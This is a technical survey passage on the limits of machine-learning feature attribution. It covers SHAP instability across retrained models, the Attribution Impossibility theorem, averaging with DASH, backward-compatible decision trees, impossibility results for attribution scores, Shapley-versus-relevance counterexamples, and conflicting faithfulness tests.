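In early work on robustness, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in 2019 that small changes to an input can greatly alter a neural network's attributions, even when the predicted class stays the same. The altered attributions can still describe the model accurately, though researchers often treat the change as a fault in the attribution method.

Suppose F(x) = max(X₁, X₂). At the input (1.00, 0.99), only X₁ affects the output, so its gradient is 1 and that of X₂ is 0. At (0.99, 1.00), the gradients swap, although the prediction is still 1.00. Both sets of gradients are correct. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495 at the first input. They also swap at the second, but each changes by only 0.01. The gradient describes the model's slope at a single point, while the Shapley value compares the input with a distant baseline,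 so it is much less sensitive to small changes in the input. The feature ranking reverses under both methods, so comparing only rankings would not reveal this difference.

More recent studies compare explanations of neighbouring records. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos calculated the average similarity between each record's scores and those of its two nearest neighbours. Of the three surrogates they tested, the neural tree had the highest similarity on four datasets and the lowest on three, so smoother splits don't reliably give smoother explanations. They also proved that the gradient of a neural tree is continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount. However, the proof applies to one fitted tree, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for every input. Continuity also doesn't limit how fast the scores can change.

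One has to query the model around both inputs to tell whether such a change is an error. In a tree-based rental model, raising the temperature from 15.0 to 15.1 degrees might cross a threshold and change the forecast, in which case the explanation should change too. If the model responds to every feature in the same way at both temperatures, any difference in the scores is probably noise.

### New data for the same model

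Marginal SHAP values compare a prediction with the average prediction over a background dataset, so they change when that dataset does. If an analyst draws another 200 records from the same two years of bicycle rentals, the difference is sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. If the analyst switches from all days to winter days, the new scores are correct for a different comparison, between the prediction and the average prediction for winter days. Software usually doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a report on the scores should identify the background records.

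A global ranking also depends on the evaluation data, because it averages the scores over those records. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on the breast cancer data, each with its own random split into training and test records, and found 162 unstable pairs. When they kept one split and changed only the training seed, 102 pairs were unstable. They attribute the difference to the changing test records. But a new split also changes the training records, so part of the difference could come from the models.

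### Equally good models that differ

Retraining can change an explanation even when it has no effect on accuracy. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two measurements that are almost always equal, and model A computes 2·X₁ while model B computes 2·X₂. The models make nearly the same predictions, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to X₁ in model A and to X₂ in model B. Both explanations are faithful, because wrong values in X₂ would corrupt model B's predictions without affecting model A's.

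Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. In the breast cancer data, for example, the features worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues trained boosted-tree models on this data, the two features' order of importance differed between 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

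Two features are likely to swap places in the importance order only if they can replace each other and have similar importance on average, so correlation alone isn't enough. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time because one is clearly more important than the other. In a dataset of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, all the correlated pairs kept their order.

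Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable only while the training data stays the same. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost 50 times on the same data with random sampling of rows and columns turned off, and got 50 identical models. When they kept the sampling off but trained each model on a different 80% of the records, 45 pairs became unstable, compared with 67 when they used random row sampling on the same data. A company that fixes the seed can therefore still see its ranking change when it retrains on next month's data.

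### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about rankings. It uses three properties:

- Faithful: whenever a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for two features in the same correlated group, some pair of models ranks them in opposite orders. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

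To prove this, suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it puts either perimeter above area or area above perimeter. Say it puts perimeter first. Because it is stable, it does this for every model, including one that gives area the higher score. But faithfulness to that model requires area to come first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts area first, the same argument works with a model that gives perimeter the higher score.

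This definition of faithfulness is so strict that it rules out a stable ranking even without requiring completeness. One model ranks perimeter above area and another reverses them, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Allowing ties helps only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may tie two features but must never reverse a model's order. Caraker and colleagues adopt this weaker definition later, when they count a tie as perfectly faithful.

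The proof does not depend on SHAP, decision trees or the strength of the correlation. It requires only one model with the opposite order, so it does not show how often the problem arises. Caraker and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected accuracy and the two scores exchanged. If the training procedure is also symmetric between them, each order is equally likely, and any fixed ranking disagrees with half the models.

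Real features are rarely so symmetric. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gaps are roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the average order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 50% for a gap of zero, 16% for a gap of one standard deviation and 2% for a gap of two. The theorem rules out a perfect ranking in all these cases, but a ranking that matches 98% of models is still very useful.

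This impossibility theorem is about many models, and it doesn't rule out ranking the features of one model correctly. Other impossibility theorems concern what attribution scores reveal about a single model.

### How strongly boosted trees favour one feature

Caraker and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The core theorem needs no axioms beyond the Rashomon property. Their estimates of how unequally a model scores two similar features need further axioms about how training works, and the checked proofs show only that the estimates follow from those axioms.

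For gradient-boosted trees, the reasoning starts with the feature that the first tree uses for its first split. Once the model has used X₁, only the part of X₂ that X₁ can't predict is still useful. If the two have a correlation of ρ, that part is 1 − ρ² of the variance of X₂. The axioms therefore assume that X₁ gets T/(2 − ρ²) of the splits in T boosting rounds and X₂ gets (1 − ρ²)·T/(2 − ρ²). They also assume that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of the two scores is then

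1/(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 this is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. In 100 rounds, X₁ would get 84 splits and X₂ would get 16.

Caraker and colleagues measured a much smaller imbalance at the same correlation, with ratios of split counts between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. This is partly because one split captures only 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. With this correction, the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.64·ρ²) and predicts about 2.1, close to the 2.0 they found for trees with a single split. The corrected formula doesn't work for trees of depth three, where the ratio stayed near 1.3 at almost every correlation. The assumption that scores are proportional to split counts also held only roughly, and less well for deeper trees. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

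The ratio between the two scores is also separate from the chance that their order changes. If two features are interchangeable, which one leads is random, whether it scores five times as much as the other or 1% more. In a random forest, for example, the trees don't build on one another, so the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows, but one feature will usually still score slightly higher. A reader could tell from the scores that the two features are almost equal, but not from the ranking alone.

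### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had a pair of features, with a correlation above 0.5, that three or more of the 20 models ordered differently from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others.

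A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking, and a dataset with 126 features has 7,875 pairs. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair that changes order in just over 10% of cases. But the test can also make a stable pair look unstable. A pair that changes order in 5% of cases has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would look unstable would be 90%. The survey shows that some instability is normal in datasets with many features, but it doesn't tell us much about how much of a typical ranking is affected.

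The model's settings mattered less. On eight of the datasets, the share with an unstable pair was between 50% and 75% for three combinations of tree depth, learning rate and number of trees.

### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to explain many models instead of one. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works as follows in its basic form:

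1. Train M models with the same procedure and different seeds.
2. For each model, calculate every feature's average absolute SHAP value over the test records.
3. Average these values over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average gap by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie.

They recommend averaging at least 25 models. On artificial data with correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which feature pairs changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. In another artificial test, the rate fell below 1%. But for worst perimeter and worst area, it fell only from 45% to 30%.

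The number of models needed, M, depends on the average gap between the features, Δ, and the standard deviation of that gap, σ. To limit reversals to 5%, M must be at least 2.71·σ²/Δ². Twenty-five models are enough only if the average gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. For perimeter and area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but this is probably because they had trained only 50, so there was only one way to choose them. The normal approximation gives a reversal rate of about 14% for 50 models.

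Averaging doesn't settle the order of two features that are exactly interchangeable. Their averages will always differ slightly, and chance decides which is higher, however many models there are. The test in step 4 is essential because only it turns this meaningless difference into a tie. A tie can also mean that there were too few models to detect a real gap, so it is safer to read it as "no detectable difference" than as "equal importance".

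This takes M times the usual training time. To reduce that, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only for pairs that remain uncertain. They also offer a single-model check, which tests whether two features appear in a similar share of the model's trees. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed almost three-quarters of the unstable pairs.

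### Whether an average explains any model in use

One objection to averaging attributions across models is that people deploy a single model, which the average may misdescribe. If a bank uses model A, which computes 2·X₁ and ignores X₂, an average over models like A and B still gives X₁ and X₂ equal importance. An engineer who relied on the average would wrongly expect a fault in X₂ to affect the bank's decisions.

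Caraker and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish between explaining a particular model and explaining what a training procedure tends to learn, and say that DASH does the latter. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend its own SHAP values with a warning about unstable pairs. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements help predict cancer, because the result shouldn't depend on a seed.

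The advice Caraker and colleagues give lenders is less convincing. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, five correlated income features and 25 models, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling applicants that a group of tied features is jointly responsible. But if the lender's model used salary and ignored bonuses, it would be wrong to tell an applicant that both led to the rejection. The applicant is entitled to a reason based on the features the lender's own model used, even if another model would have led to a different one.

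Scoring correlated features as a group avoids some of this conflict. If we always replace X₁ and X₂ together with values from the same record, the pair gets nearly the same score in models A and B, because the two models agree on realistic inputs. This score is stable and faithful to whichever model the bank uses. An engineer who wants to know which of the two measurements the model uses would still need the separate scores.

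Conditional masking has a similar effect because it gives the same scores to models that agree on all realistic inputs. If X₁ and X₂ were always equal, each would get half the credit in both models. When the correlation is high but not perfect, the scores are close and their order can still change. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem extends to conditional scores when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. They tested this with the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which is a form of marginal masking, and they caution that the test isn't definitive.

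### Why partitions change

Partitions can change more abruptly than scores because a tree must choose one split at each node. The small rental table, for example, can be split equally well on working day or on hour. The first partition shows the effect of the hour on each kind of day, and the second shows the effect of a working day at each hour. When splits tie like this, the order of the columns or a slight imbalance in the sample determines which partition the reader sees.

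A change at the root affects every split below it. Each half of the data now contains different records, so the next split may use a different feature, or the same feature with a different threshold. Lower splits are less certain even when the root stays the same, because a node two levels down has about a quarter of the root's records, which doubles the sampling error when comparing candidate splits. If each of the seven splits in a tree of depth three had a 90% chance of recurring in a new sample, independently of the others, the whole tree would recur only 48% of the time.

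The FD-Trees that Laberge and colleagues grew on the bicycle-hire data fit this pattern. The root split was always on working day, presumably because it was much better than the alternatives, while the later splits varied. Surrogate trees have the same weakness, and the Rand index comparisons between samples were designed to measure it.

If a second run on the same model produces a different partition, neither partition is necessarily wrong, because several can describe the model equally well. The analyst can compare how much disagreement or interaction each tree leaves on new records. If the amounts are similar, the difference is a matter of presentation, and the analyst can choose the tree that readers find easier. If one tree leaves much more, its splits probably followed noise in the sample. Growing the tree on several subsamples also shows which splits recur, and only those deserve much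 interpretation.

### Keeping a tree's explanations consistent after retraining

When the model is itself a decision tree, retraining can change both its predictions and the rules that people have learned to rely on. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, modified CART to limit this. The explanation of a prediction is the box that contains the record, with a lower and an upper bound for each feature. For a record x with m features, one of Suzuki's measures of change is

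δ(x) = (1/2m) · Σⱼ (|lⱼ − l′ⱼ| + |uⱼ − u′ⱼ|)/σⱼ

Here lⱼ and uⱼ are the bounds for feature j in the old tree, l′ⱼ and u′ⱼ are the bounds in the new one, and σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation. If a tree doesn't test a feature, the bounds are the feature's lowest and highest observed values.

Suppose an old rental tree with ten features has one split, at a temperature of 15 degrees, and the standard deviation of temperature is 8. If the new tree splits at 18 degrees, a record on a cold day has a δ of (3/8)/20, or about 0.02. If the new tree splits on humidity at 60% instead, the temperature bound moves from 15 degrees to its maximum, say 40, and the humidity bound moves from 100% to 60%. With a standard deviation of 20 for humidity, δ is (25/8 + 40/20)/20, or about 0.26. A new feature therefore counts as a much larger change than a new threshold. Suzuki also tested simpler measures based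 only on which features appear in the explanation, which would give the new threshold a change of zero.

The modified algorithm chooses splits greedily, as CART does, but tries to minimise

average prediction loss + λ · average δ

where the average of δ covers only the records that the old tree predicted correctly. There is little reason to preserve the explanation of a wrong prediction. If two splits are nearly tied on accuracy, even a small λ favours the one that keeps the old rule, so the penalty works where ordinary trees are least stable.

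Suzuki tested the method on ten datasets, with 100 random divisions of each. The old tree was trained on 500 records, and the new one on those plus 500 more. With a small λ, the new tree gained about as much accuracy as an ordinary CART tree while its explanations changed less. A larger λ reduced the changes further but also reduced the gain in accuracy. Penalising changes in the bounds worked better than penalising changes in the list of features, and made the new tree more likely to keep the old tree's correct predictions. Training took at most about twice as long as with CART.

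DASH achieves stability by changing the explanation and leaving the model alone, so the explanation may not describe any model in use. Suzuki's algorithm instead changes the model, so the explanation is always exact, but the model may be less accurate. The same penalty could in principle be added to surrogate trees or regional partitions. This could lower the trees' fidelity or leave more interaction within the regions, and an analyst can measure either effect.

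Suzuki hasn't yet tested the method with people, so it is still unknown whether users benefit. The penalty could also make forecasts less accurate when the world has changed since the old tree was trained. If a new railway line altered when people hire bicycles, for example, a new tree that kept the outdated rules would be consistent with the old one but forecast less accurately. Suzuki considers it an open question which explanations to preserve in such cases.

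## What attribution scores provably cannot tell

Some theorems, unlike the Attribution Impossibility, apply to a single fixed model, even when the scores are exact. They concern questions people often use scores to answer, such as whether raising a feature's value would raise the prediction.

### One score for a rising and a falling forecast

If a model has only one feature, its SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose that temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 40 degrees, and that two rental models use only the temperature t:

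- Model A: F(t) = 200 + 2.5·t
- Model B: F(t) = 350 − 0.75·(t − 20)²

Both models have an average forecast of 250 and forecast 275 rentals at 30 degrees, so temperature scores +25 in each. One more degree would raise model A's forecast by 2.5 rentals and lower model B's by about 16. The positive score means only that the forecast is above average.

A score of zero also doesn't show that a feature has no effect. At about 31.5 degrees, model B's forecast equals its average, so temperature scores zero, but one more degree would lower the forecast by about 18. Yet Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

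### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extended this problem to any number of features. Their theorems, which appeared in PNAS in 2024, cover every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline data. This is the efficiency property of Shapley values.
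- Linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorems also assume that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline data lies outside that neighbourhood. Finally, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

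A user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The behaviours could be rising and falling, or changing and staying flat. The user sees the scores and applies some rule to choose. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models with the second. The main theorem is that, for every rule,

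specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that no rule can tell apart:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any target score.
2. Take a model that uses only the feature in question and has the chosen behaviour near the input. By linearity and completeness, the other features score zero and this feature scores F(x) minus the average.
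3. Change the model's predictions outside the neighbourhood until the average produces the target score.
4. Repeat this for the opposite behaviour with the same target.

The two models now have identical lists of scores. We could raise model B's forecasts for cold days until the average reached 300. Temperature would then score −25 at 30 degrees, although nothing near 30 degrees had changed. A smaller δ doesn't help, because the score still depends on predictions far from 30 degrees.

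This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't mean scores mislead half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and with a baseline where the mean of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of models. These functions are very simple, and trained networks need not resemble them. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients also performed about as well as guessing in most cases.

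### What restores the inference

One remedy is to know more about the model. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so a user who knows the mean can work out the slope. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* makes this point in defence of SHAP and extends it to additive models, where a SHAP dependence plot traces the shape of the effect. For model B, the plot would show the decline above 20 degrees, which can't be seen from the single score of +25.

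Another is to use a method suited to the question. For a small enough change, the gradient shows whether the prediction rises or falls. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Model B forecasts about 289 at 29 degrees and about 259 at 31 degrees, so two queries are enough to show that its forecast drops from the first point to the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for such queries when the task is to find out whether a feature has any effect nearby. Suppose the prediction can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. A test that queries n random points never reports an effect where there is none, and its chance of finding a real one is

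1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries find the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Limiting the rate of change does not by itself exempt SHAP from the impossibility theorem.

### Why a total and a local slope conflict

The gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, but it doesn't sum to the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) showed in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that this trade-off is unavoidable for piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks. Within one linear piece, such a model computes w·x + b, where w is the list of slopes and b is a constant. Scores that depend only on w and b stay the same throughout the piece. In general, such scores can't be complete, even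 in the loose sense that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input.

The reason is that a piece with d features has d slopes and one constant, but there are only d scores. If two pieces have the formulas 2.5·t + 200 and 2.5·t + 100, the gradient is 2.5 in both, so you can't tell from the gradient whether the forecast at 30 degrees is 275 or 175. The conflict disappears in networks without constant terms, where the gradient and the input are enough to recover the output. SHAP has the opposite weakness. Its scores add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they have to reflect predictions outside the local piece.

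### How simple the model has to be

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask how much a user must already know about a model before an explanation adds anything. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the user could not rule out knowing only the prediction being explained.

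By this definition, marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores for an input depend only on the overall average prediction and on predictions at points that share at least one exact feature value with that input. With continuous features, other records almost never do. A deep enough tree can put each of these records in its own tiny leaf and predict anything there without changing the scores. This remains true after any finite number of explanations, and even if the model is a sum of single-feature trees.

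SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited and the user knows the limit. A tree of depth K can make at most 2ᴷ different predictions, so once it has used all its leaves to fit enough other records, it cannot also match arbitrary scores. Gradients similarly become informative if the user knows how fast the slope can change.

The definition counts only what the user can rule out with certainty, so a bizarre tree that no training procedure would produce can still make SHAP uninformative. Ruling out even one pattern makes an explanation informative, but that is far from enough to make it useful. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

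### Predictions for inputs that never occur

When features are correlated, the impossible inputs behind marginal scores can decide how the credit is divided. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and half the records have the value 1. The model forecasts 100 when both are 0 and 300 when both are 1. Its forecasts for mixed inputs have no effect on its accuracy, but they determine how SHAP divides the 100 rentals between the forecast of 300 and the average of 200:

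| F(1, 0) | F(0, 1) | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 100 | 250 | −150 |

All three models make the same forecast for every real record. In the third, X₂ gets a large negative score only because the model forecasts 900 for an input that never occurs. Training does not correct that forecast because the training loss never includes it.

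Günther and colleagues prove a general version for models that are constant within each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative about these models when the data fills the grid. If the data lies only on the diagonal, where two features are equal, and the user knows the average prediction, SHAP becomes uninformative. Changing the model's values in cells off the diagonal can then produce the required scores without affecting its prediction for any real data point. Slack and colleagues' attack, which builds a model to mislead explainers, also relies on changing predictions where there is no data.

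### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a different criticism, based on logic. They consider sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. They began searching for cases where Shapley values conflict with relevance in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023).

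Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 only if X₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. This is its whole truth table, with the 16 inputs grouped by how many of X₂, X₃ and X₄ are 1:

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

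The input to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the model returns 0. Fixing X₂, X₃ and X₄ at 0 guarantees this output, and no set of features that omits any of them does. These three features are therefore relevant, and X₁ is irrelevant.

To compute the SHAP value of X₁, suppose that all 16 inputs are equally likely. The value of v, the average output given the known features, depends on how many of the other three we already know to be 0:

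| Other features known | v without X₁ | v with X₁ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, X₁ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others. Its score is therefore the average of the four changes, 11/64, or about 0.172. All four scores must sum to 0 − 3/16, and the relevant features are interchangeable, so each gets about −0.120. The irrelevant feature, X₁, therefore has the largest score in absolute value.

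Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at some input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score at some input. Across all pairs of function and input, the shares are about 10% and 0.16%. These shares don't measure how often the problem affects trained models, because they give every possible truth table equal weight and most of those tables look random.

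*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) later proved that such functions exist for any larger number of features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that counterexamples should come from practical classifiers by arguing that the number already found is enough evidence. These counterexamples show that the conflict can occur in many functions, but not that it is common in practice.

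Another objection was that these examples require SHAP to treat class labels as numbers. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answered it with models that predict numbers. In one small example of this kind, the output is 1 whenever X₁ = 1. When X₁ = 0, it is −1/2 if X₂ = 0 and 3/2 if X₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), X₁ alone guarantees the output and X₂ is irrelevant, yet X₁ scores zero and X₂ scores 1/4. X₁ scores zero because learning it before X₂ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it after X₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

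*Null importance* (2026) points out that the converse of the dummy property does not hold, because a feature can change v in ways that cancel out and still score zero.

### Changing the game or the standard

One reply keeps the Shapley formula and changes v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the conflict to the use of average predictions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) implements an alternative in which v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, v is 1 only when S contains X₂, X₃ and X₄, so each of those three features scores 1/3 and X₁ scores zero.

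These scores are consistent with feature relevance but lose other information. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. They also always sum to 1 instead of to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For numerical predictions, the user also has to decide how large a change must be to count.

Computation is another obstacle. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so an efficient general method can't give zero to exactly the irrelevant features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tool, nuSHAP, which checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs for complex models, so an input outside the sample could still violate it.

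They compared the five highest-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris data. They conclude that the two tools have essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the iris result.

The other reply is that logical relevance is only one possible standard. In the four-feature example, X₁ can't change the output at (0, 0, 0, 0) as long as the other features stay at 0. But at (0, 1, 0, 0), changing X₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the model does use X₁. Even if we know nothing else about the input being explained, learning that X₁ = 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The score of 0.172 is a correct average of such changes.

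*Null importance* defends this view in general terms, since each choice of v defines its own kind of relevance and zero means something different for each. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to alternatives to the Shapley value, recommends checking whether the top-ranked feature changes under a different rule. If it does, the user needs to find out what each rule measures, but need not distrust them all.

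This reply is convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but less so as a defence of how people use SHAP. If an applicant asks which details led to a rejection, a high score for a detail that made no difference would serve them badly. However, Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" scores as those that conflict with relevance, and their examples don't measure whether people make worse decisions. Relevance also shares a weakness with marginal SHAP. Its strict form requires a guarantee over every possible input, so a feature can be relevant solely because of a combination of values that never occurs.

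### Whether regions escape these limits

These theorems weren't proved for partitions such as those of GRANITE or GADGET, so most of their implications for regional explanations are inferred. The closest direct result concerns anchors, which explain a classification with a box around the input and the share of inputs in the box that get the same class. Günther and colleagues prove that, for trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if that share is 100%, but with a share of 95% the tree could still assign any classes to any finite set of other inputs. A user can therefore draw firm conclusions from a region only if they know that the behaviour holds throughout it or that the model is simple.

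Partitions that remove interactions don't help with the rising and falling example. Model B has only one feature and therefore no interactions, so GRANITE would not divide its input space. Splitting at 20 degrees by hand wouldn't be enough either. Model B's average above 20 degrees is still 250, so temperature still scores +25 at 30 degrees, even though the forecast falls throughout that region. An effect curve for the region would show the fall.

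Splitting can also remove one conflict between scores and relevance but create another. If a tree splits the four-feature example on X₁, then X₁ scores zero in both regions. This score is consistent with X₁ being irrelevant at (0, 0, 0, 0), but conflicts with its relevance at (0, 1, 0, 0).

Impossible inputs also remain. Within a region of working days, for example, marginal masking can still combine July with freezing temperatures.

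Partitioning helps most where the model is nearly linear inside a region, because the scores and the feature means then determine the slopes. An analyst can test whether the model is nearly linear at new points in the region, but without a limit on how fast the model can change, a finite number of tests can't rule out a narrow exception between the points. For a small tree ensemble, the analyst can check the whole region by listing all the thresholds inside it and testing every box between them.

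## How faithfulness is tested

An explanation can misdescribe the model even if it comes from a high-fidelity surrogate, agrees with other methods and stays the same between runs. More direct tests of faithfulness change something, usually the input, and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent, so the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

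### Three common tests

Let F(x) be the model's output for the input, such as the probability of the class it predicts, and let R be the features that an explanation names as important. Three widely used tests are:

- Infidelity = average of (sum of the removed features' scores − [F(x) − F(x without those features)])²
- Sufficiency = F(x) − F(x with only R)
- Comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without R)

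Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the error when the scores are used to predict how much the output changes as features are removed. The formula above is for features that are either present or absent, and the general version also allows partial changes. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced the other two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in 2020. Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the chosen features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when they are removed. A faithful explanation should have low infidelity, a low sufficiency value and a high comprehensiveness value.

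These tests can prefer opposite explanations. Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "great, not bad" a score of 1, and gives these scores to parts of it:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| great | 0.8 |
| not | 0.2 |
| not bad | 0.9 |
| great, bad | 0.3 |

One explanation ranks "great" as the most important word, and another ranks "not" first. "Great" does better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.2, against 0.8 for "not"). "Not" does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better (0.7, against 0.1 for "great"). "Great" is nearly enough to produce the rating by itself, but removing it changes little because "not bad" is also positive. "Not" means little alone, but without it "bad" lowers the rating.

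Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also disagree with both other tests. Their model has four features and outputs 20 for the full input, and they compare three lists of scores. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, R is the set of the two highest-scoring features.

| Scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
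| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list does better on one test. The tests conflict because the features interact. Removing only the third feature lowers the output by 2 and removing only the fourth lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict can arise even without a word like "bad" that counts against the prediction.

A simpler check is whether the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with the completeness property pass this check automatically. SHAP has this property, so the check can't show whether its scores divide the total correctly among the features.

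### The choices inside a test

Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published tests in this form, including these six:

| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | the change the scores predict | average |
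| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger falls for sets with higher scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | R removed | a fall | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked features removed step by step | a fall | average |
| Sufficiency | only R kept | no fall | one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added outside the top-ranked features | no change | average |

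Small differences between the rows affect the results. Doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the faithfulness correlation. If the output rises when only R is left, this counts as a good result under sufficiency, but the prediction gap on unimportant features gets worse with any change in the output, up or down.

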